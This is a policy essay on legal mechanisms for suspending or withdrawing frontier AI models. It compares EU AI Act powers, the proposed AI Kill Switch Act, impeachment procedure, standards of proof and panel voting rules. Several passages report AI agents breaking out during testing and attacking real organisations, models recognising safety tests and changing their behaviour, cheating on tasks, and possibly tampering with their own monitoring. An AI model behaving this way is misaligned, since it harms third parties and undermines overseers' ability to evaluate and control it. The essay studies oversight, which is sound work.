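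Perez's incident study suggests such gaps in authority matter in practice. Perez found no stop in roughly 80 percent of cases, and where a stop had been possible, legal authority was often missing. The study used two language models, which followed a protocol he had fixed in advance.

The design has two weaknesses besides the missing near-misses. Two language models can make the same mistakes because companies train them on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human experts. Judging whether someone could have stopped a system also involves events that never happened, and even a careful human coder would often have to guess from a short description. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the broad finding that authority is often missing. That finding seems believable, partly because Perez's separate survey found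 so few binding rules about stopping. He also notes that American state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most complete authority of the four. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. A case against one of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", could go through five steps:

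1. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to give its reasons.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider to hand over documents and information.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
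4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, and Article 93 applies the same words to models. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that customers already have. Neither has to be permanent. Recalling a hosted model would presumably mean blocking European users, and the provider could keep the model running elsewhere.

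Article 93 oddly sets a looser written test for its harshest remedy than for a milder one. The Commission can demand risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition, so on its face the Commission needs only to find the step "necessary and appropriate". However, EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall.

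Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter is urgent. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider and close the case. If it goes ahead with a decision, the provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, but it stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

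The EU's arrangement is closer to a single decider with a good source of alerts than to a two-stage design. The panel and the Commission only loosely resemble the House and the Senate, because the Commission can open a case without an alert and need not act on one it receives. The Commission also selects the panel's members, gathers the evidence, evaluates the model, decides on the remedy and sets the fine. The member states' board advises but cannot block a measure. The Commission has worked in much the same way in competition cases for decades, and the EU has relied on its courts to correct the bias that can result.

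The alarm is still valuable because the panel's experts can formally notify the Commission of a danger that neither the provider nor the Commission's own staff has raised.

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 14, 2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The AI Office was investigating both companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 17, 2026).

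A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission was therefore still at the second of the five steps more than four months after gaining these powers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. The legal theory seems to be that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers this, given its exemption for research.

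### The AI Kill Switch Act's procedure

The American bill is much faster. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9917 with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its chances may be better in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post.

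The case would often begin with the company, which would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, would then decide whether an incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but could issue the order without their agreement.

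Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company has 48 hours after the secretary orders a shutdown to ask for reconsideration, and the request does not pause the order. The same secretary decides the request, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, it counts as refused. The company has 60 days from the original order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

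The secretary therefore brings the case, decides it and hears the first appeal. The rule about silence helps the company in one way, because the secretary cannot keep it waiting indefinitely. But it also lets the secretary reject the company's arguments without responding to any of them, which would leave a court with less reasoning to review.

The bill also does not specify how closely the D.C. Circuit should examine the secretary's judgment. Courts reviewing agencies normally ask whether a decision was reasonable and supported by evidence, and they tend to defer on technical questions. Appeals courts can ordinarily pause an order while they hear a case, and the bill does not prevent this. Asking the secretary to reconsider might delay a company's appeal, since courts often treat an order as not yet final while the agency is considering a party's request to change it, so a company with a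 strong case might do better to go straight to court.

A fine would require more procedure than a shutdown. The secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining a company for disobeying an emergency order, but not before issuing the order, because a fine can wait for a hearing and an emergency can't. But the shutdown may cost the company more than the fine, which is at most $20 million a day. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model would lose about $55 million in revenue for each day it was offline. The fine alone might not make a company that size comply, although the secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

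After issuing an order, the secretary has to check that the company has complied and send Congress a report explaining the decision. Congress can use the report to investigate, but it cannot reverse the order without passing a law.

### Other bills in Congress

Several newer proposals would give the main decision to the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the department to oversee testing of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

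Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. Schiff introduced it on December 3 as part of a package described in his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. Requiring approval before release resembles the Senate's confirmation of a new judge more than it resembles impeachment. A sitting official stays in office until someone proves a case for removal, while a nominee has to win approval first. Under a licensing rule, the company has to make its case, and the government does not have to accuse anyone.

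The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release, and would gain emergency power to order a halt almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months, so the secretary could stop models before the system for producing evidence about them was fully working.

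The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began in July as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. Trahan published an outline of a stronger version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal partner. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

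In the Senate, majority leader John Thune negotiated with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the government could block a release under the bill, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text. They were also considering whether the Secretary of Commerce should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

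None of these proposals has become law. Most of those that name a decision-maker name a cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire at any time. This makes one person clearly responsible, but it does not protect a company the president has a grievance against.

### Separation, speed and expertise

American law generally allows the same regulator to bring a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on suspending his license, reasoning that officials could usually keep an open mind. In formal hearings, however, federal law bars an agency's investigators and prosecutors from helping to decide the same case, though it exempts the heads of the agency.

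An AI regulator could lawfully both bring a case and decide it, and the usual argument for allowing this is speed. The Senate took almost nine months to convict Porteous after his impeachment, while a model that is helping people break into hospital computer systems could do great harm in an afternoon. Hamilton also worried about delay. In Federalist No. 65, he considered a special court made up of state officials and objected that slow decisions would hurt the innocent and give the guilty time for intrigue.

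The need for speed is a good reason to let one official issue the first order, but a much weaker reason to let the same official hear the appeal, because the model is already offline by then. Aviation law separates these roles. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can immediately suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate. The holder has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding at the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and the board has five days to decide. If it finds no emergency, the suspension stops applying while the rest of the appeal continues.

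Those are the same deadlines as in the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress could keep them but send the company's petition to someone other than the secretary. The government could stop a model just as quickly, and someone who had not made the original decision would answer the petition.

A separate agency would not fully solve the problem of faction. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the members of most such boards, and one determined to punish a company could pressure both agencies. Federal judges are the reviewers safest from this pressure because the president cannot remove them. But a judge may struggle to tell whether a new test result shows a serious danger or a flaw in the test.

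Expertise is the harder problem. Relatively few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them work for the companies that build such models or may want to later. Splitting them between an accusing agency and a judging one could leave both short of staff. As a compromise modeled on the Senate's trial committees, a small technical panel could examine the model and write a public or classified record, without recommending an outcome, and a court could decide on that record. The judges would still depend heavily on how the panel described the evidence, so the company and the government would both need a chance to challenge its account.

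Separate review also does nothing about missed suspensions. If the House never accuses an official, the Senate has nothing to try, and if the Secretary of Homeland Security never issues an order, a court has nothing to review. Giving more people the power to stop something does not guarantee that anyone will use that power. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of a Boston-area subway escalator in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button.

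More people should be able to force a decision on whether to stop a frontier model, but not just anyone should be able to stop it directly, because a rival or a prankster would do so. Congress could adopt a stronger version of the EU's expert panel, whose formal alerts would require the secretary to order a stop or explain in writing, within days, why none was needed. The panel would have to be selective, because a secretary who received an alert every week would soon start refusing them with a form letter.

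## How strong the evidence must be

The standard of proof is how sure someone deciding a case, such as a senator, a cabinet secretary or a judge, must be before acting. American criminal courts convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Most civil lawsuits require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than false. For especially weighty civil decisions, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, courts require "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the other two.

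The choice of standard of proof can change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of O.J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted of murder in 1995. A victim's family later won a civil lawsuit against him over the same killing.

### The Senate leaves the choice to each senator

The Constitution sets no standard of proof for impeachment, and the Senate has never adopted one. It came closest in 1986, at the trial of Harry Claiborne, a federal judge whom a jury had convicted of filing false tax returns. As Ripy (1999) recounts in *Standard of Proof in Senate Impeachment Proceedings*, Claiborne's lawyers asked the Senate to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They argued that the Constitution describes impeachment in criminal terms, such as "try" and "convicted", and that the consequences for the judge were grave enough to justify the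 highest standard.

The House managers asked for a preponderance-of-the-evidence standard. They said the criminal standard protects people who could lose their life, liberty or property, while the Senate can take away only an office. They also thought the accused already had enough protection, because both chambers had to act and two-thirds of the senators had to agree.

Several senators asked what rejecting the motion would mean. The presiding officer answered that each senator could still use any standard, including reasonable doubt. The Senate then voted the motion down, 75 to 17, and convicted Claiborne two days later. Senator Orrin Hatch said he had applied the criminal standard anyway, because the House had based its charges on a criminal conviction.

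The question came up again in 1989, when a committee met to organize the trial of Judge Alcee Hastings. Senator Joseph Lieberman asked what guidance earlier impeachments offered on the standard of proof. Senator Warren Rudman replied that Lieberman would not find any, because "it is what is in the mind of every Senator."

Some legal scholars have looked for a middle position. Ronald Rotunda favored clear and convincing evidence, reasoning that impeachment is serious but cannot lead to prison. Charles Black, who published a handbook on impeachment during the Nixon inquiry in 1974, disliked both usual standards. He objected that a preponderance standard would let the Senate remove an elected president despite substantial doubt, and that the criminal standard could keep a president in office even if every senator believed him guilty of corruption. Black suggested an "overwhelming preponderance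 of the evidence", and he thought stating a high standard aloud would remind senators not to assume the worst of someone they disliked.

A national commission on judicial discipline considered all three standards in 1993 and recommended none of them. It did note that the main drawback of leaving the standard open is that neither side can know in advance how much it has to prove. That drawback would be worse if a single official decided whether to stop an AI model. Differences among a hundred senators' standards at least partly average out, but one official could demand strong proof against a favored company and weak proof against a disfavored one. With no set standard, a court reviewing the order would also struggle to find that the official had made a mistake.

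### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A rule for AI models should therefore state a standard of proof, and its drafters can choose one systematically by comparing the harm each kind of error would cause. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The trial judge had found him responsible on a preponderance of the evidence, while acknowledging that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court ruled that the reasonable-doubt standard applied. Justice John Marshall Harlan, agreeing, wrote that the choice of standard reflects "the comparative social costs of erroneous factual determinations". If convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, a court should demand much more proof.

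The same reasoning applies to a frontier model. Let C be the loss from suspending a model that was safe enough to run, and let L be the loss from leaving a dangerous model running. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the available evidence.

If the regulator suspends the model, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it leaves the model running, the expected cost is p × L. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

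p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how C compares with L. Each traditional standard of proof therefore implies a view about how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The table uses the numerical interpretations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though lawyers disagree about whether the standards should have numbers.

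| Standard of proof | Common numerical reading | Implied cost of a wrongful suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Above 50 percent | Equal to the loss from a missed one |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75 to 80 percent | 3 to 4 times the loss |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Above 95 percent | 19 times the loss |

To check the last row, set C / (C + L) equal to 0.95, which gives C = 19L. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* treats this maxim as a weighting of the two harms. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is about 91 percent.

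That ratio makes sense for sending people to prison but is hard to defend for taking a model offline for a few weeks, because it would mean the interruption is many times worse than the harm a dangerous model might do.

### Suspension and withdrawal need different standards

In an example with invented numbers, a wrongful suspension would cost the provider and its customers $200 million, and leaving a dangerous model running would cause a net loss of $5 billion. The threshold for suspension is then a probability of 200 / (200 + 5,000), or about 4 percent, that the model is dangerous.

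Now suppose that permanently withdrawing the model would cost $10 billion if the model were safe, and that the alternative is to return it to service. The threshold for withdrawal is then 10 / (10 + 5), or about 67 percent.

If the evidence puts the probability of danger at 10 percent, leaving the model running has an expected cost of $500 million, compared with $180 million for suspending it and $9 billion for withdrawing it. The regulator should therefore suspend the model, but the evidence is far too weak to justify withdrawing it.

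Suspension and withdrawal therefore need different standards of proof. A 67 percent threshold for both would leave many dangerous models running while regulators investigated, and a 4 percent threshold would lead regulators to permanently withdraw models that were almost certainly safe. American law already treats permanence as a reason to require more proof. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that a state needs more than a preponderance of the evidence to end a parent's rights, partly because the loss is final.

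The 67 percent figure is also based on returning the model to service as the alternative to withdrawal. If the regulator can keep the model suspended while it investigates, withdrawal prevents no additional harm during that time. Withdrawal is then preferable only when further investigation is unlikely to settle the matter or the suspension has become too expensive.

Because the threshold applies to future danger, a regulator can have good reason to act without being sure what has already happened. Suppose investigators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model tampered with its own monitoring, and a 50 percent chance that it is dangerous if it did. The probability of danger is then at least 15 percent, well above the 4 percent needed for suspension. A law that first required proof of the tampering by a preponderance of the evidence would forbid the suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act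 could have this effect, depending on how sure a court expects the Secretary of Homeland Security to be that a covered incident has occurred.

### Problems with the formula

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows the probability p. Frontier models have not caused enough disasters for anyone to calculate a rate, so people have to judge it. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Wigmore, who observed that no one had invented a way to measure the intensity of human belief.

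However, the formula can work with imprecise estimates. In the example, two experts who put the probability of danger at 6 percent and 40 percent should both favor suspension and oppose withdrawal. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of a threshold, as 1 percent and 10 percent do.

Speculation about enormous losses is a more serious difficulty. If an official asserts that a model could cause $10 trillion in damage, the probability of harm needed to justify a $200 million suspension drops to 0.002 percent. Hardly any company could prove that its model was safer than that. The law should probably require evidence of a certain quality, such as a specific finding that outsiders can reproduce, before anyone does the arithmetic. The EU AI Act's phrase "serious and substantiated concern" seems to have this purpose, and it does not depend on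 anyone's estimate of the worst case.

The parties will also dispute the costs. A provider will count its lost revenue and its customers' disrupted work, while a regulator may give both little weight. L should include only the harm that a stop would prevent. If people could do most of the same damage with a rival's model, suspending this one prevents less of it. According to Perez, Anthropic made this argument about its own models in June 2026. In the example, if a stop would prevent only a fifth of the loss, L falls to $1 billion and the threshold for suspension rises from 4 percent to about 17 percent.

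Even a dangerous model may do useful work, which users lose when it goes offline, so the example uses a net loss. If the $5 billion were the gross harm, and the model were worth $10 billion to its users whether or not it was dangerous, withdrawing it would cost more than it saved even if the danger were certain.

Low thresholds produce many false alarms, and each mistake may cost more as they accumulate. If a regulator suspended 25 models, each with a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, it would expect to be wrong about 24 of them. At $200 million each, those mistakes would cost $4.8 billion, slightly less than the $5 billion saved by the one correct suspension. But after several false alarms, customers might move to open-weight models that no one can recall, and companies might fight orders they would once have obeyed. If the average cost of a mistake rose to $300 million as a result, the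 24 mistakes would cost $7.2 billion, more than the policy would save.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a weekly safety check wrongly flags a safe model 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model has about a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A regulator should therefore treat one alarm among many checks as weaker evidence than the same alarm from a single test, and repeat the check before acting if there is time.

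According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow raised a broader objection in 2012, that a standard of proof also affects how people behave before any case begins. Demanding stronger evidence makes penalties less likely and so weakens deterrence. A low standard of proof would encourage AI companies to build safer models but might also discourage thorough testing. Regulators could reduce that second effect by punishing companies much more severely for concealing a danger than for the danger itself.

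### Where the evidence would come from

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterward. Whoever decides whether to suspend or withdraw a system would receive the results as test findings from outside evaluators, logs of what the model did, and reports from the developer.

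Logs are usually the best evidence of past conduct, but someone has to search them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations. It had found the attacks by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some relevant transcripts. The company found these, and a fourth incident, in August while collecting records to share with METR.

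Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the conduct of other versions of Claude and might share their blind spots. It also seems important that the fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider.

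AISI treats the number of cheating attempts that one of its monitors caught as a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed some. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A log with no recorded incidents may therefore become weaker evidence that a system has behaved well.

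An outside report can correct for a developer's bias toward its own models. In one AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October alongside an independent AISI report. Both organizations considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

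A decision-maker who had only the developer's report might not have learned that the explanation was in doubt. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop would be based on. This seems better than depending on voluntary cooperation, which a company can end when the findings start to threaten its product.

### Models that recognize tests

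The disagreement over Mythos 5's successors matters because a safety test is useful only if a model's behavior in the test predicts its behavior elsewhere. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether each model thought it was looking at a test. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored older ones from the same company. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings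 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about how models behave in the institute's own pre-release testing. In 96 percent of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

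A model may consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. A more relevant figure comes from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model scored evidence from Mythos's internal activity and classified 43 percent of the transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

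Experiments on that question have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The author spent a few days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

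In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one might fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. This may explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

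Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that test scores give an optimistic upper limit on how safely a model will behave in use. Their data are less clear. On average, 35 open-weight models complied with 18 percent of harmful requests. Compliance fell to about 13 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader, but it also fell to about 12 percent when the prompt described the situation as real. A model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to most measures of how its behavior changed. The models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

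### How much a clean result should count

A clean test result is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have failed the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator starts with a 10 percent probability that a model is dangerous, and that its test detects four out of five dangerous models and never fails a safe one. After a clean result, the probability of danger falls to about 2 percent, which is below the 4 percent threshold in the earlier example, so the regulator should leave the model running.

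Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognize the test and behave well three-quarters of the time. It would then pass 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, and a pass would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 8 percent. The regulator should suspend the model even though it passed.

Ten clean results from the same test would add little to the first if the model recognized the test every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with two security cameras pointed at the same place from a similar angle. If one records a passerby who merely looks like the suspect, the other probably will too, so counting the two recordings as independent overstates the evidence.

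Bad test results are more reliable than good ones when a model may think the test isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the Mythos 5 incident for AISI. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real. This seems right for a suspension, where the threshold is low. Before permanently withdrawing a model, a regulator should take more seriously the possibility that it behaves better in real use, as the OpenAI models apparently did.

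*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Declining is reasonable for an evaluator but not for a regulator, because the model keeps running if the regulator doesn't decide.

It could instead ask for evidence about the size of the problem. Evaluators can run the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test, and a clean result should count for more if the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between its models' behavior in tests and in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight should rely mainly on staged releases, live monitoring data and incident handling. Such evidence is harder for a model to anticipate,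 but it becomes available only after some users have been exposed to the danger, so the early stages of a release would have to be small.

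## What a two-thirds vote does to the error rate

A voting rule sets how many members of a group must agree, whatever standard of proof they apply. Changing the rule changes how many mistakes the group makes, even if nobody reads the evidence any better. With all 100 senators present, conviction takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can keep an official in office.

### Why the Constitution requires two-thirds

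The delegates left little explanation for the two-thirds rule. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Impeachment Trial Clause* calls it a significant innovation and suggests that the delegates came to think a simple majority would make conviction too easy. They had precedents in New York's constitution, which required two-thirds for impeachments, and the Articles of Confederation, which required nine of the thirteen states to agree before the country went to war or made a treaty.

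In Federalist No. 66, Hamilton presented the two-thirds rule as a protection for the innocent, in addition to the division between accusers and judges. A party with 51 senators cannot remove an opponent unless it persuades 16 others.

That protection disappears when one party holds two-thirds of the seats. *Presidential Impeachment and Removal* (Kalt, 2019) describes the Senate's 1805 trial of Justice Samuel Chase, a political opponent of Thomas Jefferson's party, which held 25 of the 34 seats. The party needed only 23 votes to convict but fell short because six of its own senators refused. Their restraint saved Chase, and the two-thirds rule helped only because it meant a few defections were enough to acquit him.

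The rule's drawback is that a united minority can protect a guilty official. Andrew Johnson is the only president who has faced a Senate in which the opposing party held two-thirds of the seats. Every other president could survive a trial if his party stayed together. Kalt argues that the framers expected presidents to have supporters and opponents in Congress but did not foresee two permanent parties. Conviction now depends on senators who usually agree with the president. Before Donald Trump's first trial, Good Authority's *To remove Trump from office, Democrats need these GOP senators* (2019) ranked senators by ideology to find who would probably cast the 67th vote. The likely 67th votes were solid conservatives such as John Thune and Lindsey Graham, well to the right of the party's moderates.

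To measure how often a two-thirds rule removes officials who should stay or keeps officials who should go, we need to know which officials deserve removal. People still disagree about that in the historical cases, but the author of a simple model can specify it in advance.

### A nine-member panel

Imagine a panel of nine experts who vote on whether to stop an AI system. Each member judges correctly 70 percent of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe, and no member's mistakes make another's more likely. If p is the probability that one member votes to stop the system, the probability that exactly k of n members do so is

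P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. This is the binomial formula.

If the system is dangerous, p is 0.7. Under a two-thirds rule the panel stops it when six, seven, eight or nine members vote to do so:

- Six votes: 84 × 0.7^6 × 0.3^3 = 0.267
- Seven votes: 36 × 0.7^7 × 0.3^2 = 0.267
- Eight votes: 9 × 0.7^8 × 0.3 = 0.156
- Nine votes: 0.7^9 = 0.040

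The panel stops a dangerous system about 73 percent of the time. If the system is safe, each member has a 30 percent chance of mistakenly voting to stop it, but the panel stops it only about 2.5 percent of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 70% | 30% |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| One panel accuses by 5 of 9, then another decides by 6 of 9 | 66% | 0.25% |

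Requiring one more vote cuts wrongful suspensions by three-quarters but raises the share of dangerous systems left running from 10 to 27 percent. In the last row, which resembles impeachment, a separate panel of nine must first accuse the system by a simple majority, so the probability of suspension is 0.90 × 0.73 for a dangerous system and 0.10 × 0.025 for a safe one. Adding the accusing panel removes nine-tenths of the remaining wrongful suspensions and misses only another 7 percent of dangerous systems, but this result depends heavily on the two panels making their mistakes independently.

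The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) explains that he used this to argue for letting more people take part in decisions. Under a two-thirds rule, members must each be right more than two-thirds of the time for a larger panel to reliably reduce both errors. If each is right 60 percent of the time, about 60 percent of a very large panel will vote to stop a dangerous system, which is too few. Nine such members would stop it 48 percent of the time, and a hundred members who needed 67 votes would stop it only about 9 percent of the time.

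Panels with the same average accuracy can also differ in how often their majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding about which mix of voters does best for a given average. Three members who are each right 70 percent of the time reach a correct majority in about 78 percent of cases. Two members who are always right and one who is right 10 percent of the time have the same average, but their majority is always right. No real expert is always right, but a panel with a few excellent evaluators may still do better than a uniformly decent one, provided that the voting rule lets the excellent members decide the outcome without the others' votes.

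### Reversing the default

The panel can also vote on whether to restore a system that has already been suspended. Suppose this requires six of the nine members to vote that the system is safe. If the members judge as accurately as before, the two error rates swap. The panel now restores only about 2.5 percent of dangerous systems, but it keeps about 27 percent of safe ones offline.

The difference comes entirely from the roughly one-quarter of cases in which the panel splits five to four. Neither side has six votes, so the system stays as it was. A supermajority rule therefore favors the status quo, which in impeachment means keeping the official in office.

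Anyone proposing a two-thirds rule for AI should therefore first say whether the system will be running while the panel decides. Requiring two-thirds to act protects the company if the system is running and the public if it is suspended, though the rule sounds cautious in both cases.

### When members make the same mistakes

The model's least realistic assumption is independence, since senators clearly do not vote independently in impeachment trials. In *The spatial model and the Senate trial of President Clinton*, Bertelli and Grose (2006) estimated how liberal or conservative each senator was and compared this with the votes in Clinton's 1999 trial. They found that ideology predicted the votes best. In a 2019 article for Good Authority, they added that the kinds of legal argument senators made did not correlate with their votes.

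This is one trial, and a conservative senator might sincerely have thought Clinton's conduct more serious than a liberal one did. But sincere disagreement along party lines undermines the calculation as much as cynical loyalty does. Kalt cites polling from 2019, after special counsel Robert Mueller reported on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Most people in both parties thought the report was fair, but 81 percent of Democrats thought it showed that Trump had obstructed justice, and 77 percent of Republicans thought it did not.

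Suppose the nine-member panel contains a bloc of five and a bloc of four. Each bloc always votes together and is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the other. Under a simple majority rule, the bloc of five decides alone, so the panel is no more accurate than a single expert. Under the two-thirds rule, both blocs must agree, so the panel stops 49 percent of dangerous systems and 9 percent of safe ones. The threshold still protects safe systems, but the nine members provide only two independent judgments.

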